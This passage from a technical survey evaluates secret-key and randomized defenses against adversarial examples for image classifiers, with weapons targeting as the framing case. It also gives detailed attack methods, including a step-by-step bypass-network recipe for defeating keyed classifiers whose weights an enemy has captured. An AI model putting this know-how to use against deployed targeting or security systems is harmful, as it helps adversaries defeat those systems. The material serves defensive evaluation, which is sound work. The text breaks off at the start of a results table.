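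These checks take little computation. A quadratic takes two multiply-and-add operations and one comparison per activation. With the guard included, *Sitatapatra* added 7.45% to the computation of LeNet5, a small network for handwritten digits, and 5.40% to that of ResNet18. Shumailov and colleagues report an overhead of 0.64% for a third network, MCifarNet, but their operation counts give 0.78%. The plain limits of *The Taboo Trap* add almost no computation.

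The designers tuned both systems to raise false alarms on less than 1% of clean test images. That is still a lot for a weapon with a video sensor. At 30 frames a second, a 1% rate would average one false alarm about every three seconds, though the alarms would probably come in clusters because neighboring frames look alike.

The table shows how often *Sitatapatra*'s alarm caught altered images on ResNet18 with CIFAR-10 when the attacker prepared them on a network with a different key. Alteration size is the largest change to any pixel value in each image, on the 0-to-255 scale, averaged over the images.

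| Attack | Size of alteration | Images that set off the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One-step gradient | 5 | 1.15% |
| One-step gradient | 13 | 0.75% |
| One-step gradient | 23 | 20.10% |
| One-step gradient | 33 | 93.02% |
| Projected gradient descent, 50 steps | 13 | 0.29% |
| DeepFool, 50 steps | 26 | 7.63% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 64 | 95.50% |

Shumailov and colleagues claim to detect more than 95% of all adversarial examples on ResNet18, but their detailed results support this only for the Carlini and Wagner attacks. The alarm mostly caught changes that a person would also notice, and it almost never caught changes near the common budget of 8/255. On LeNet5 it missed every image from the projected gradient and DeepFool attacks. It also missed every image from the one-step attack at budgets up to 0.35 (about 89/255), and caught only 22% at a budget of 0.6. The researchers say they reported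 their worst-performing keys, so other keys may do better.

*The Taboo Trap* had the same weakness. On a small CIFAR-10 network, a one-step attack with a budget of 0.02 (about 5/255) cut accuracy to 4%, and the alarm sounded for only 4% of the images that fooled the network. On ResNet18, the alarm caught 91% of successful one-step attacks at a budget of 0.08 but at most 5% of successful DeepFool attacks. These were standard attacks, not designed to avoid the alarm. Shumailov and colleagues accept that iterative attacks can break the defense and present it as protection against large-scale attacks that use little computation. They also compare it on LeNet5 with two detectors that need more computation. MagNet added 20% to the computation and caught all the DeepFool images, while *The Taboo Trap* caught 14%. SafetyNet caught 82% to 92% but needed more than 20 times the network's computation.

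Some keys also work better than others. When Shumailov and colleagues trained LeNet5 with three sets of limits, the alarm caught 94%, 92% and 61% of images from the same projected gradient attack. Stricter limits improve detection but make the network harder to train. A maker would therefore have to train and test the network for each key, rather than simply drawing one at random as with an ordinary cipher.

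If the weapon holds its fire when the alarm sounds, an enemy can also protect a truck by painting it so that it always sets off the alarm, whether or not the paint fools the classifier.

### Tracing an attack to a key

An alarm could also help the defender find out which unit the enemy studied. Cryptographers call this traitor tracing, and pay-TV companies would use it to find the smartcard that pirates had copied. A military could use it to identify which key family to replace.

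Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea with four keys. For each key, they generated adversarial examples on a network that used it. They then trained a simple classifier on 5,000 of these images to identify the key used for each, and tested it on 10,000 others. In the table below, precision is the share of images attributed to a key that came from it, and recall is the share of a key's images that the classifier attributed correctly. The permitted range follows from each polynomial, assuming activations are never negative.

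| Key | Permitted activations | One-step attack: precision / recall | All attacks mixed: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.1x^2-x+2<3$ | 0 to 10.9 | 0.90 / 0.90 | 0.81 / 0.29 |
| $x^2-22x+120<10$ | 7.7 to 14.3 | 0.90 / 0.89 | 0.85 / 0.28 |
| $2x^2+3x+5<6$ | 0 to 0.28 | 0.53 / 0.72 | 0.34 / 0.33 |
| $2x^2+4x+5<6$ | 0 to 0.22 | 0.56 / 0.35 | 0.30 / 0.69 |

With one kind of attack and clearly different keys, tracing worked about 90% of the time. The last two keys set almost the same limit, and the classifier often confused them. Attack images made against the last key also worked against the one above it. With three kinds of attack mixed together, the classifier was right only about 40% of the time, compared with presumably 25% for guessing. Even for the two clearly different keys, it missed more than 70% of the images in this mix. A defender who acted on a single traced image would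 often re-key the wrong family.

The results suggest giving families keys that are far apart. That limits the number of useful keys, because a network can work with only a limited range of activations.

### A secret first and last layer

The 2023 design by MaungMaung and colleagues tunes only the first and last layers of a public network, which takes one pass through ImageNet's 1.28 million training images for each key. The tuned network classified 71.98% of clean images correctly, compared with 80.15% for the public network.

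The defended network was 64.74% accurate against an attacker who prepared altered inputs on the public network. It was 70.65% accurate against an attacker who tuned a copy with a guessed key and prepared the inputs on that copy, so imitating the defense was less effective than ignoring it.

A defender who knows the key could avoid the loss of accuracy without any training, by reordering the weights of the public patch embedding to cancel the shuffle. But the protected network would then compute exactly what the public network computes, so every alteration that fools the public network would fool it too. The design is robust to that attack only because tuning does not reach this exact solution, which probably also accounts for some of the lost accuracy.

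In a follow-up paper later that year, *Efficient Key-Based Adversarial Defense for ImageNet by Using Pre-trained Model*, MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya (2023) gave each device its own key and tuned more of the network. They started from a vision transformer, a network that cuts a picture into patches and learns how the patches relate to one another. They tested full tuning, which adjusts all 86.57 million weights, and LoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to some of them. With LoRA, they trained only 1.38 million numbers.

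The table gives ImageNet accuracy in percent, and the attacks have a budget of 4/255. Without a defense, the transformer scored 85.10% on clean images and 0% under attack.

| Tuning | Shuffled block | Clean images | Attack prepared on the public network | Attack prepared on a copy tuned with a guessed key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 4 × 4 | 83.40 | 78.76 | 81.45 |
| Full | 8 × 8 | 82.62 | 78.84 | 80.68 |
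| Full | 16 × 16 | 82.02 | 78.69 | 79.58 |
| LoRA | 4 × 4 | 81.12 | 78.44 | 51.56 |
| LoRA | 8 × 8 | 79.94 | 78.69 | 7.62 |
| LoRA | 16 × 16 | 79.71 | 78.96 | 0.73 |

Full tuning gave much better results than the earlier design and, with the smallest blocks, lowered clean accuracy by less than 2 points. The LoRA networks did almost as well on clean images and against attacks prepared on the public network, but at the larger block sizes their accuracy collapsed when an attacker copied the tuning method with the wrong key. MaungMaung and colleagues suspect that LoRA doesn't let the first layer adapt fully to the shuffle. Whatever the cause, LoRA networks tuned with different keys must have responded to alterations in nearly the same way at those sizes, so the key gave very little protection. Testing only with attacks on the public network would not have revealed this.

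Full tuning took about 15 hours per key on four Nvidia A100 processors, or 60 processor-hours, and LoRA took about 20 hours on one. Neither the first paper nor the follow-up tests an attacker who has copied the tuned weights.

### Several keyed transformers

An enemy with a working unit doesn't need the key, because the unit applies it to every picture the enemy submits. Iijima, Shiota and Kiya (2024) showed how much this matters in *A Random Ensemble of Encrypted Vision Transformers for Adversarially Robust Defense*. They used AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, to test a transformer trained on images shuffled in 16-by-16 blocks with one secret key. Three of the attacks use gradients. The fourth, Square Attack, submits a picture many times with different changes and uses the model's answers to improve the changes.

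On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, the keyed transformer scored 97.69% on clean images and at least 93.78% against each gradient attack. Under Square Attack, its accuracy was 0.43%, about as low as the undefended network's.

The designers then trained four transformers, each with its own key, and averaged their outputs, but this raised accuracy under Square Attack only to 1.54%. Averaging three or all four of the outputs, chosen at random for each picture, raised accuracy under the full AutoAttack to 76.29%, and to 79.85% with five transformers. The random choice makes the answers vary from one query to the next, so the attacker can't easily tell whether a change has helped. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, four transformers scored 79.75% on clean images and 66.33% under AutoAttack.

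There are only five ways to pick three or four outputs out of four, so an enemy in a laboratory could submit each picture many times and average the answers. Iijima and colleagues don't report testing this. They compare their accuracy with that of the best adversarially trained networks, which scored 71.07% on CIFAR-10 under the same attacks, but those networks don't rely on a secret. Every decision also requires running all four transformers, which is a heavy computing load for a small drone.

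Using several keys might limit the damage when some of them leak. Iijima and colleagues ran a gradient attack on the CIFAR-10 system, varying how many keys the attacker knew. Accuracy was 98.22% with no leaked keys, 95.65% with one, 27.86% with two and 0.26% with all four. *Enhanced Security against Adversarial Examples Using a Random Ensemble* (Iijima, Tanaka and colleagues, 2023), the group's first report on the design, had reported similar results. With two leaked keys, the attack fooled the random ensemble on 71.74% of images and the plain average of four transformers on 97.25%.

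On a weapon, the four keys would be in the same unit, and an enemy who can read one can probably read the others. A leak of just one key is likely only if the maker stores the keys in separate chips with different protections.

The ensemble relies on networks with different keys making different mistakes. *On the Transferability of Adversarial Examples between Encrypted Models* (2022) supports this, reporting that keyed scrambling made attacks transfer less well between models. The benefit seems to depend on the architecture, though. *On the Adversarial Transferability of ConvMixer Models* (2022) found that scrambling brought no such improvement for ConvMixer, the type of network that MaungMaung and colleagues used for their secret patch embeddings.

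### Locks against unauthorized use

Access-control schemes such as *SpanKey* also put a key inside the network, but only to stop unauthorized people from using it. The owner keeps a secret table $B$ with a few rows. For each run, the system mixes the rows at random to get a key $k = \alpha^{\mathsf T}B$ and uses it to scale the activations $h$ in some of the layers:

$$h' = h \odot \big(1 + \gamma \tanh(k)\big)$$

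The symbol $\odot$ means that each activation is multiplied by its own factor, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the effect. The network has an extra output class for rejection and is trained to choose it when the key is wrong. On CIFAR-10, the network scored 90.3% with a correct key and 0% with a wrong key or none.

The paper doesn't test the lock against adversarial examples. A weapon in service always runs with the correct key, so an altered picture goes to an unlocked network whose training gave it no particular resistance to alterations. The lock is also easy to remove once the weights leak. On handwritten digits, replacing the last layer and training for ten rounds on 50 labeled images restored accuracy to 97.9%, compared with 64.8% for a network trained from scratch on the same images.

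When the designer trained the CIFAR-10 network only with correct keys, without teaching it to reject wrong ones, it scored 90.4% with a correct key and 90.1% with a wrong one. The network had learned to ignore the key, which the *SpanKey* paper calls key absorption. The defenses against adversarial examples described so far also train only with the correct key. The LoRA-tuned transformers may have learned to ignore their keys in a similar way, and a designer can check for this by measuring how well the finished network works with wrong keys.

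Other keyed designs protect the stored weights from tampering. Duan, Bai and Yang (2026), in *Toward a Generalized Defense Across Sparse, Continuous, and Structured Parameter Attacks*, consider an enemy who changes a model file before the system loads it. One part of their defense uses secret values to reorder and rescale the channels of each layer, replacing its weights $W$ with

$$\widetilde W = P\,W\,Q^{-1}$$

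where $P$ and $Q$ are keyed matrices. The neighboring steps change to match, so the network's output stays exactly the same. The enemy then finds it harder to tell which weights would do the most damage if altered. But because this step leaves the output unchanged for every input, an altered picture that fools the original network also fools the reordered one.

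## Drawing new random choices for every input

A weapon's maker can avoid storing a secret key by having the system draw new random numbers each time it classifies a picture. The numbers might decide how far to rotate the picture before it enters the network, and the system discards them afterwards. An enemy who takes the weapon apart finds no key, and the owner has no key to replace.

An enemy who captures the weapon finds the program that draws the random numbers, and can learn from it which rotations are possible and how likely each one is. The enemy can then repeat the process in a laboratory as often as needed, and lacks only the outcome of the next draw. With a fixed secret key, by contrast, every decision depends on one hidden value, even if the enemy knows how the maker picked it.

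### Where designers put the randomness

Many designs randomly alter the input image. The best known is BaRT, from *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense* (Raff, Sylvester and colleagues, 2019). It has 25 ways to alter an image, such as reducing the number of colors or adding noise. For each image, the system randomly chooses several of them, their settings, and the order in which to apply them. Each alteration is easy to beat on its own, but the designers hoped that no single attack would work against all the combinations.

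NVIDIA's *Combating Adversarial Attacks with a Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT)* gives the main results on ImageNet. BaRT lowered a 50-layer network's accuracy on unattacked pictures from 76% to 65%. Under attack, its accuracy was 0% without the defense, 16% with five transforms per picture and 36% with ten. The transforms took a few hundred milliseconds per picture, while a weapon that processes 30 frames a second has 33 milliseconds for each.

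Other designs put the randomness inside the network. Random activation pruning, for example, sets a random selection of each layer's activations to zero on every run. This takes little computation, but noise strong enough to hinder an attacker also disturbs decisions on clean pictures. Designers often compensate by running the network many times and taking a vote. The original form of randomized smoothing, which adds noise to the picture, used 100 noisy copies per decision.

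A system can also pick one of several networks at random for each input. The reason, given in *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019), is that networks with the same architecture but different starting weights have weak spots in different places. MaungMaung and colleagues chose at random from five secret pairs of first and last layers, each trained for its own key. Compared with using a single pair, this lowered clean accuracy by less than half a percentage point and left accuracy against attacks prepared on the public network unchanged. Each decision still takes one pass through the network, but the maker must tune and store every pair.

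### Averaging over the draws

An attacker who computes a gradient through one random draw may find that it is wrong for the next. The standard answer is expectation over transformation (EOT), in which the attacker averages the gradients from many draws before each step:

$$x_{i+1} = x_i + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sgn}\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \nabla_x L\big(f(t(x_i,r_j)),\,y\big)\right)$$

Here $r_1,\dots,r_m$ are separate random draws, $t$ is the random transformation, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\mathrm{sgn}$ keeps only the direction of each pixel's change. The rest of the attack is ordinary projected gradient descent.

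For example, suppose three gray pixels all have brightness 100 and feed a single unit with weights (7, −2, −2). As in the four-pixel example, the attacker wants to lower the score. Before each decision, the system randomly shifts the three values in a circle by zero, one or two places. The score is 300 for all three shifts.

An attacker who may change each pixel by 8 and looks only at the first draw would darken pixel 1 and brighten the other two. Averaging the weights over the three draws gives (1, 1, 1), so the better attack darkens all three pixels.

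| Draw | Weight on pixels 1, 2, 3 | Score, one-draw attack (92, 108, 108) | Score, averaged attack (92, 92, 92) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No move | 7, −2, −2 | 212 | 276 |
| One place | −2, −2, 7 | 356 | 276 |
| Two places | −2, 7, −2 | 356 | 276 |
| Average | 1, 1, 1 | 308 | 276 |

An attack built on any one of the three draws works well on that draw but raises the average score. The averaged attack lowers the score on every draw. Taking many small steps, each based on one draw, would also fail here, because two of the three draws favor brightening any given pixel.

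Real defenses seldom vary this much. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) repeated earlier successful attacks without the averaging, adjusting only the number and size of the steps.

| Defense | Gradients used with averaging | Success | Gradients used without averaging | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random cropping | 30,000 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
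| Random rescaling | 30,000 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| Random activation pruning | 5,000 | 100% | 500 | 100% |

The attacks on two other defenses still succeeded at least 96% of the time. An ordinary attack with many steps already averages over a defense's limited randomness. Averaging several random draws at each step helped when the randomness was strong, as in randomized smoothing with heavy noise. There, with 1,000 gradients per picture, the attack forced a chosen wrong answer 40.3% of the time using ten draws per step and 34.8% using one.

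### Attacking the barrage again

BaRT was harder to evaluate because some of its transforms, such as JPEG compression, have no useful gradient. Its designers trained small networks to imitate the transforms and used the gradients of those networks instead. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) checked this method in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*. They rebuilt BaRT because its code was not public, and tested it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 16/255.

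The rebuilt system had a clean accuracy of 88.10%. Its robust accuracy was 52.32% when the attack used the imitation networks, 36.49% when it ignored the transforms in computing gradients, and 25.24% when it used exact gradients wherever they existed. The attack was weaker with the imitation networks than without them, partly because each of their output pixels depended only on input pixels fewer than 11 places away, so the networks could not reproduce a crop that moves pixels much farther.

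Sitawarin and colleagues then tried to build the best random-transform defense they could. They used 33 transforms, all with usable gradients, and tuned the settings by automatic search. The defense's measured robustness depended heavily on the choice of attack.

| Attack | Imagenette, budget 16/255 | CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.04% | 81.12% |
| AutoAttack with averaging | 85.46% | 61.13% |
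| Plain EOT | 70.79% | 33.83% |
| Their own attack | 6.34% | 29.91% |

Their attack also averages over draws, but it averages the network's scores before computing the loss, which is the highest wrong-class score minus the right class's score. It gives more weight to gradients that pass through the network's shortcut connections, which agree better between draws. It also uses momentum, so each step carries over part of the previous ones. These changes help the attacker cope with gradients that vary from draw to draw. Without momentum, the attack left accuracy on Imagenette at 51%.

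On CIFAR-10, adding adversarial training to the random defense raised its robust accuracy to 41.30%. Two adversarially trained networks without randomness scored 45.30% and 46.89%.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer papers usually include an averaged attack, though often not a strong one. *DRIFT* (2025) reports that BaRT and JPEG compression fell below 10% accuracy on two architectures at a budget of 4/255, while its own defense kept more than 50%. Those attacks ran for 40 steps, but Sitawarin and colleagues needed more than a thousand steps before accuracy on their defense began to level off, so *DRIFT*'s figure may be too high.

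The same doubt applies to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), which presents a random defense for CIFAR-10. It reports 81.81% accuracy under Square Attack, against 86.81% on clean images. Accuracy under projected gradient descent kept falling as the number of steps rose to 100. The paper takes this decline as a sign that the gradients are informative, but the decline also means that a longer attack might lower accuracy further. The paper also uses AutoAttack's mode for random defenses. When Sitawarin and colleagues tested that mode on a system using Imagenette pictures, it left accuracy at 88.62%, while their own attack reduced accuracy to 6.34%.

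*Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) is more careful. It combines predictions from random variations of each picture and tests this defense against an attacker who averages over those variations. The paper claims robustness only against attacks prepared on another model and calls defense against a fully informed attacker an open problem.

Fresh randomness helps against an attacker who can submit only a few pictures, but an enemy with a sealed unit can submit many. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) tested Square Attack with up to ten answers averaged per step and a maximum of 10,000 queries per picture, which would take less than six minutes at 30 pictures a second. The attack succeeded almost 80% of the time against one earlier random-noise defense and 70% against two others. The paper's own defense held up better and cut the success rate by at least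 about 45%.

An attacker can also try again. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) points out that if a random classifier gets an altered picture right with probability $p$, it gets it right $N$ times in a row with probability $p^N$. At $p = 0.95$, the chance of getting all 30 frames in one second right is about 21%, assuming independent draws. This matters most when the enemy needs only one mistake, and would matter less for a weapon that combines its answers over many frames.

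Lucas and colleagues also replaced fresh draws with fixed ones and attacked the fixed versions directly. One of the defenses was DiffPure, which adds noise to a picture and then uses an image-generating model to remove both the noise and any alteration. Under the same attack on CIFAR-10, DiffPure scored 88% with fresh noise, 83% when it alternated between two noise patterns, and 67% with a single pattern. Most of its protection therefore came from the clean-up, not from the attacker's uncertainty about the noise.

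### Why training cancels the protection

Random transforms reduce accuracy on clean pictures, so designers train the network on transformed pictures until it copes with them. Gao and colleagues argue that this removes the protection. They call a classifier $F$ invariant if

$$F(t(x,r)) = F(x) \quad \text{for every draw } r \text{ and every input } x$$

If this holds exactly, an attacker can leave the transform out, attack $F$ alone, and get an altered picture that works under every draw.

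They prove the trade-off for a classifier whose input is a single number. Inputs from the two classes cluster around −1 and +1, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the classifier predicts the class from the input's sign. The defense adds a random number with mean 1 to the input. The table gives the values of their formulas when the random number has a standard deviation of 1 and the attacker can shift the input by 0.5.

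| System | Clean accuracy | Correct answers that survive the attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Random number added | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Same, classifier retrained | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| Same, with a vote over many draws | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the third column, where the defense helps at first, but the benefit disappears as retraining and voting restore clean accuracy. In the last column, which counts all inputs, the defense never helps. It only adds errors, which make the remaining correct answers look more robust.

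The same pattern appeared with BaRT on Imagenette, using up to six transforms and an attack budget of 8/255. Training the network on transformed pictures raised its clean accuracy above 90%, and the attack's success rate rose to nearly 100%.

### Whether the argument covers a fixed key

The proof depends on the network working for every random draw. A network with a fixed secret key has to work with only that key, and its designers want it to fail with any other. Training therefore doesn't push it toward invariance to the key, so the proof doesn't apply.

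The four-pixel unit described earlier has weights (3, −1, 1, −2) and a secret pixel order. An attacker without the key could average over all 24 possible orders, which gives each pixel a weight of 0.25, and then darken all four pixels by 8 to lower the score by 8. With the key, the attacker could lower it by 56. If the maker instead drew a new order for each picture and trained the unit to give a picture the same score in every order, the four weights would have to be equal, and the averaged attack would be the best possible one.

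A keyed network can still become invariant to the key by accident, as the LoRA-tuned transformers with large blocks may have done. A network that fails with wrong keys isn't necessarily safe either. The bypass network that defeated 4-by-4 shuffling didn't need the original network to be invariant, because it learned to compensate for the one key in use. An enemy who has read the key doesn't need to average over possible keys.

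A random choice among keyed networks falls between the two cases. Each network has to work with only its own key, so training doesn't force invariance, but the pool is small. MaungMaung and colleagues tested an attacker who tuned imitation layers with guessed keys and averaged over them. The attack succeeded on 8.46% of pictures with one imitation pair and 14.77% with five. An enemy who copied the five real pairs and their keys could average over the whole pool exactly. Even an attack that does this may understate the danger, because *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* reports that the usual gradient attacks miss weaknesses in systems that pick a network at random, and presents an attack that exploits them.

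## Testing the defense against an attacker who holds the weights

In the first capture case, the enemy has copied the classifier's weights out of storage and knows how the defense works, but doesn't have the key. An evaluator can start with tests that take little compute, which are sometimes conclusive, and work up to the one attack designed specifically for keyed defenses. The evaluator has the key and uses it to check whether altered images fool the real system, but should not use it to prepare the attacks, with one exception described below.

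Designers' own tests are a poor guide to how well a defense will hold up. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined thirteen defenses from leading machine learning conferences, none of which relied on a secret. Almost all the designers had tried adaptive attacks, but many had reused an attack that beat an earlier defense without fitting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues got past all thirteen, each time with a simpler attack than the designers had used.

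### Running the weights without the key

The first test is to skip the keyed step and feed images straight into the captured network. The digit classifier in *SpanKey* got 99.0% of test images right with the correct key. Without the keyed step, it got 0.9% right and rejected 99.2%, although its designer had never trained it to reject inputs without a key.

Yet the same network became useful again with only a new last layer and 50 labeled images, so the test is better at ruling out a bad defense than at confirming a good one. If the network works well without the key, or with wrong keys, the key protects very little and the evaluator can stop testing. The LINAC classifier passes, since it averaged around 30% accuracy over 100,000 wrong keys and never exceeded 57%.

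### How wrong gradients look like robustness

An attacker with the weights can compute how the loss depends on the classifier's inputs. To alter a picture, however, the attacker needs to know how the loss depends on the pixels, which pass through the unknown keyed step before reaching the classifier. An attacker who guesses that step wrong will change the pixels in the wrong direction. In the four-pixel example, the attacker ignored the shuffle and raised the truck score instead of lowering it. An evaluator who only counts the images still classified correctly after the attack would record this as robustness, although the unit is as sensitive to pixel changes as before.

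Researchers call this effect obfuscated gradients, and it has misled many designers. AprilPyone and Kiya acknowledge in the journal version of their paper that their defense obfuscates gradients when the key is absent. They argue that the key sets their defense apart from earlier ones that relied on the same effect and failed.

AprilPyone and Kiya's own adaptive tests seemed to support this. They tried six attacks on 4-by-4 shuffling. One averaged the gradients from 30 guessed keys and fooled the network on 1.70% of images. Another scrambled a picture with an estimated key, altered the scrambled version and then unscrambled it, which worked on 3.87%. The other four searched for the key or used a substitute model, and the best of the six fooled the network on 5.07%. All six shared a weakness because they relied on a key that the attacker had guessed or chosen, so their low success rates were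 much weaker evidence than six independent failures would have been.

One check for misleading gradients is to compare a gradient attack with an attack that uses no gradients. The gradient attack has more information and should normally do better. Rusu and colleagues tested a defense that compresses each picture with JPEG, with attacks limited to an L2 norm of 0.5. This norm is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. On a CIFAR-10 picture, the limit allows a change of about 2.3/255 to every value, or larger changes to fewer values. A gradient attack left the JPEG defense with 60.37% accuracy, while Square Attack, which uses only the model's outputs, left it with 28.33%, so the gradients were clearly poor.

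The other check is to raise the budget until the attack has to succeed. If every pixel value can change by half its full range, the attacker can turn any picture into the same plain gray, and no classifier can then get more than 10% right on ten equally common classes. One defense had a reported accuracy of nearly 40% at that budget. Tramèr and colleagues took the figure as a sign of faulty gradients, and reduced the defense's accuracy to 5% at a budget of 0.031, or about 8/255. AprilPyone and Kiya's curves stop at a budget of 32/255, and extending them to 128/255 would take little computation.

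### Attacks that use only the outputs

Attacks that don't use the network's gradients are also worth running, because a defense can make those gradients useless. One of the thirteen defenses did this by keeping only the largest activations in each layer, which made the network's output jump with small changes in the input. Tramèr and colleagues instead estimated smoothed gradients from the outputs for 20,000 slightly changed copies of the input. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 50.0% to 0.16%, so the defense had made an adversarially trained network weaker.

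An enemy who has only the weights can't attack the real system by querying it, because getting its outputs takes the key. The evaluator should run this attack anyway, and it is the only test in which the attack should use the key. It shows whether the defense offers any protection besides secrecy. The single shuffled transformer that Iijima and colleagues defeated with Square Attack offered none. *Ensemble of Key-Based Models* also concludes that keyed defenses in general resist gradient attacks but not attacks without gradients, and proposes a vote among several keyed models as a remedy.

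A very low score on this test means that anyone who can run the system can easily find harmful alterations, so the defense depends entirely on the enemy never getting a working unit or an adequate imitation of one. The score doesn't prove that the defense fails against an enemy who has only the weights.

### Alterations prepared on public networks

The evaluator should next try alterations computed on other networks. Rusu and colleagues used an undefended network and two adversarially trained networks whose weights anyone can download. At a budget of 8/255, 4-by-4 shuffling kept 60.65% accuracy against alterations prepared on the undefended network, but only 21.17% against those prepared on a network trained to withstand L2 changes. For LINAC, the figures were 81.91% and 39.20%.

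Many papers on keyed defenses prepare their transfer attacks only on ordinary networks. In these two cases, that would have overstated robust accuracy by about 40 points. The better attack uses neither the key nor the captured weights, so even an enemy who has captured nothing can run it. Robust accuracy against an enemy who holds the weights therefore can't be higher than robust accuracy under this attack.

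### Approximating the backward pass

To compute a gradient, a program runs the picture forward through the system and then works backward from the loss to the pixels. Some preprocessing steps block the backward step. JPEG, for example, rounds numbers, so a tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect and occasionally has a sudden one.

Attackers get around this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). They run the real step $t$ on the way forward and replace it with a smooth stand-in $g$ on the way back:

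$$\nabla_x L \;\approx\; \left(\frac{\partial g}{\partial x}\right)^{\mathsf T} \nabla_z L\big(f_\theta(z),y\big)\Big|_{z=t(x)}$$

The simplest stand-in is $g(x)=x$, which works for JPEG because a compressed picture looks much like the original. Rusu and colleagues ran a set of attacks that included this one on two JPEG defenses. At a budget of 8/255, the attacks reduced accuracy from 88.15% to 0.61% on one defense and from 81.17% to 2.26% on the other.

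A secret key blocks BPDA at $z=t(x)$ because the attacker can't compute the scrambled picture. The attacker can't scramble the training images either, and so can't train a stand-in for $t$ on pairs of original and scrambled pictures. "Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security", which introduced BPDA, reports that approximating the forward pass as well makes such attacks much less effective or useless.

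Rusu and colleagues found a partial way around this for LINAC. They trained their own version as a surrogate, with a key they chose, in which the small network fitted to each picture passed on its last layer's output instead of its middle layer's. That output is roughly the picture itself, so the approximation $g(x)=x$ works again. They attacked the surrogate and tested the altered images on the real system. Attacks on a single surrogate left LINAC with 62.40% to 64.59% accuracy at 8/255. Attacks on ten surrogates left 51.17%, counting an image as misclassified if any of the ten attacks succeeded. At the L2 budget of 0.5, attacks on ten surrogates left 71.89%.

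Each of those ten surrogates needed a full training run, yet a single public network did better at 8/255 (39.20%) and just as well on the L2 norm (71.92%). The backward approximation is therefore worth trying, but it is a fairly weak test of a defense.

### The bypass attack step by step

The attacks described so far either guess the keyed step or ignore the captured weights. Rusu and colleagues designed an attack called parametric bypass approximation that does neither. The classifier's weights work only on inputs scrambled in one particular way, so they hold a great deal of information about the scrambling, which the attacker can extract through training.

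1. Rebuild the classifier $f_{\hat\theta}$ from the captured weights $\hat\theta$ and freeze them, so that training can't change them.
2. Put a small trainable network $h_\psi$, the bypass network, where the keyed step used to be. Its output needs the shape that the classifier's first layer expects, which the attacker can read off the weights.
3. Train only the bypass network, on ordinary labeled pictures, so that the frozen classifier gives the right answers:

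$$\psi^* = \arg\min_\psi \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L\big(f_{\hat\theta}(h_\psi(x)),\,y\big)\Big]$$

4. Check the accuracy of the combination on pictures that played no part in training. If it is low, try another bypass network.
5. Attack the combination with any standard method. The attacker can compute every part of it exactly, so the gradients are correct for the combination:

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \; L\big(f_{\hat\theta}(h_{\psi^*}(x+\delta)),\,y\big)$$

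6. Use the altered pictures against the real system, which still has its keyed step and its key.

The attacker never runs the keyed step or looks for the key, but does need labeled pictures. Rusu and colleagues used the classifier's own training set of 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, and an enemy might not have the training set for a military classifier. The enemy could probably photograph its own vehicles instead, though nobody in these tests measured how much worse the attack gets with different pictures.

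Training the bypass takes a modest amount of computing. It took 100 passes through the training images for LINAC and 300 for shuffling, compared with 1,000 to train the classifier.

#### Why one linear layer is enough for a shuffle

In the four-pixel example, the key moved the values 200, 180, 40 and 60 into the order 180, 60, 200, 40. A shuffle is a matrix multiplication, so a linear layer (a table of weights with nothing added) can carry it out:

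$$Qx = \begin{pmatrix} 0&1&0&0\\ 0&0&0&1\\ 1&0&0&0\\ 0&0&1&0 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 200\\180\\40\\60 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 180\\60\\200\\40 \end{pmatrix}$$

The attacker doesn't know $Q$ and starts with a table $H$ that leaves the pixels where they are. With this table, the captured unit, whose weights are (3, −1, 1, −2), gives the truck a score of 340, while the real system gives it 600. The attacker then trains on labeled pictures, adjusting the 16 numbers in $H$ until the unit distinguishes trucks from other things as well as it did with the key.

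The resulting table doesn't have to be a shuffle. For example, the attacker can keep the last three rows of the starting table and change the first row to (1/3, 4/3, −1, 1/3). The unit's total weights on the original pixels are then 1, 3, −2 and −1, as in the real system, so it gives every picture the same score as the real system does. The attacker can then see that darkening the first two pixels and brightening the last two lowers the score by 56. This alteration works on the real system, even though the attacker still doesn't know the order of the pixels. A real classifier has many units reading each block, so fewer tables will work, but the principle is the same.

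A 4-by-4 block of a color picture has 48 values, so the linear layer needs 48 × 48 = 2,304 weights. The designers used the same shuffle in every block to preserve accuracy, but this also helps the attacker, because each CIFAR-10 picture gives the layer 64 blocks to learn from. The roughly 2²⁰³ possible orders offer no protection, because training adjusts all the weights at once instead of trying keys one by one. AprilPyone and Kiya's key search, which swapped two entries at a time, failed against shuffling. A linear layer can move between orders gradually by mixing pixels, which probably gives training a gradient that the key search lacked.

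### Results on block shuffling and LINAC

Rusu and colleagues tested both defenses on CIFAR-10 with the same large classifier design. The table gives robust accuracy, the percentage of pictures the classifier gets right both unaltered and under all four kinds of attack: projected gradient descent, a variant that aims at several wrong classes in turn, Square Attack and AutoAttack. Accuracy on unaltered pictures was 97.03% with shuffling and 93.08% with LINAC.

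| Where the attacker prepared the images | Shuffling, 8/255 | Shuffling, L2 0.5 | LINAC, 8/255 | LINAC, L2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
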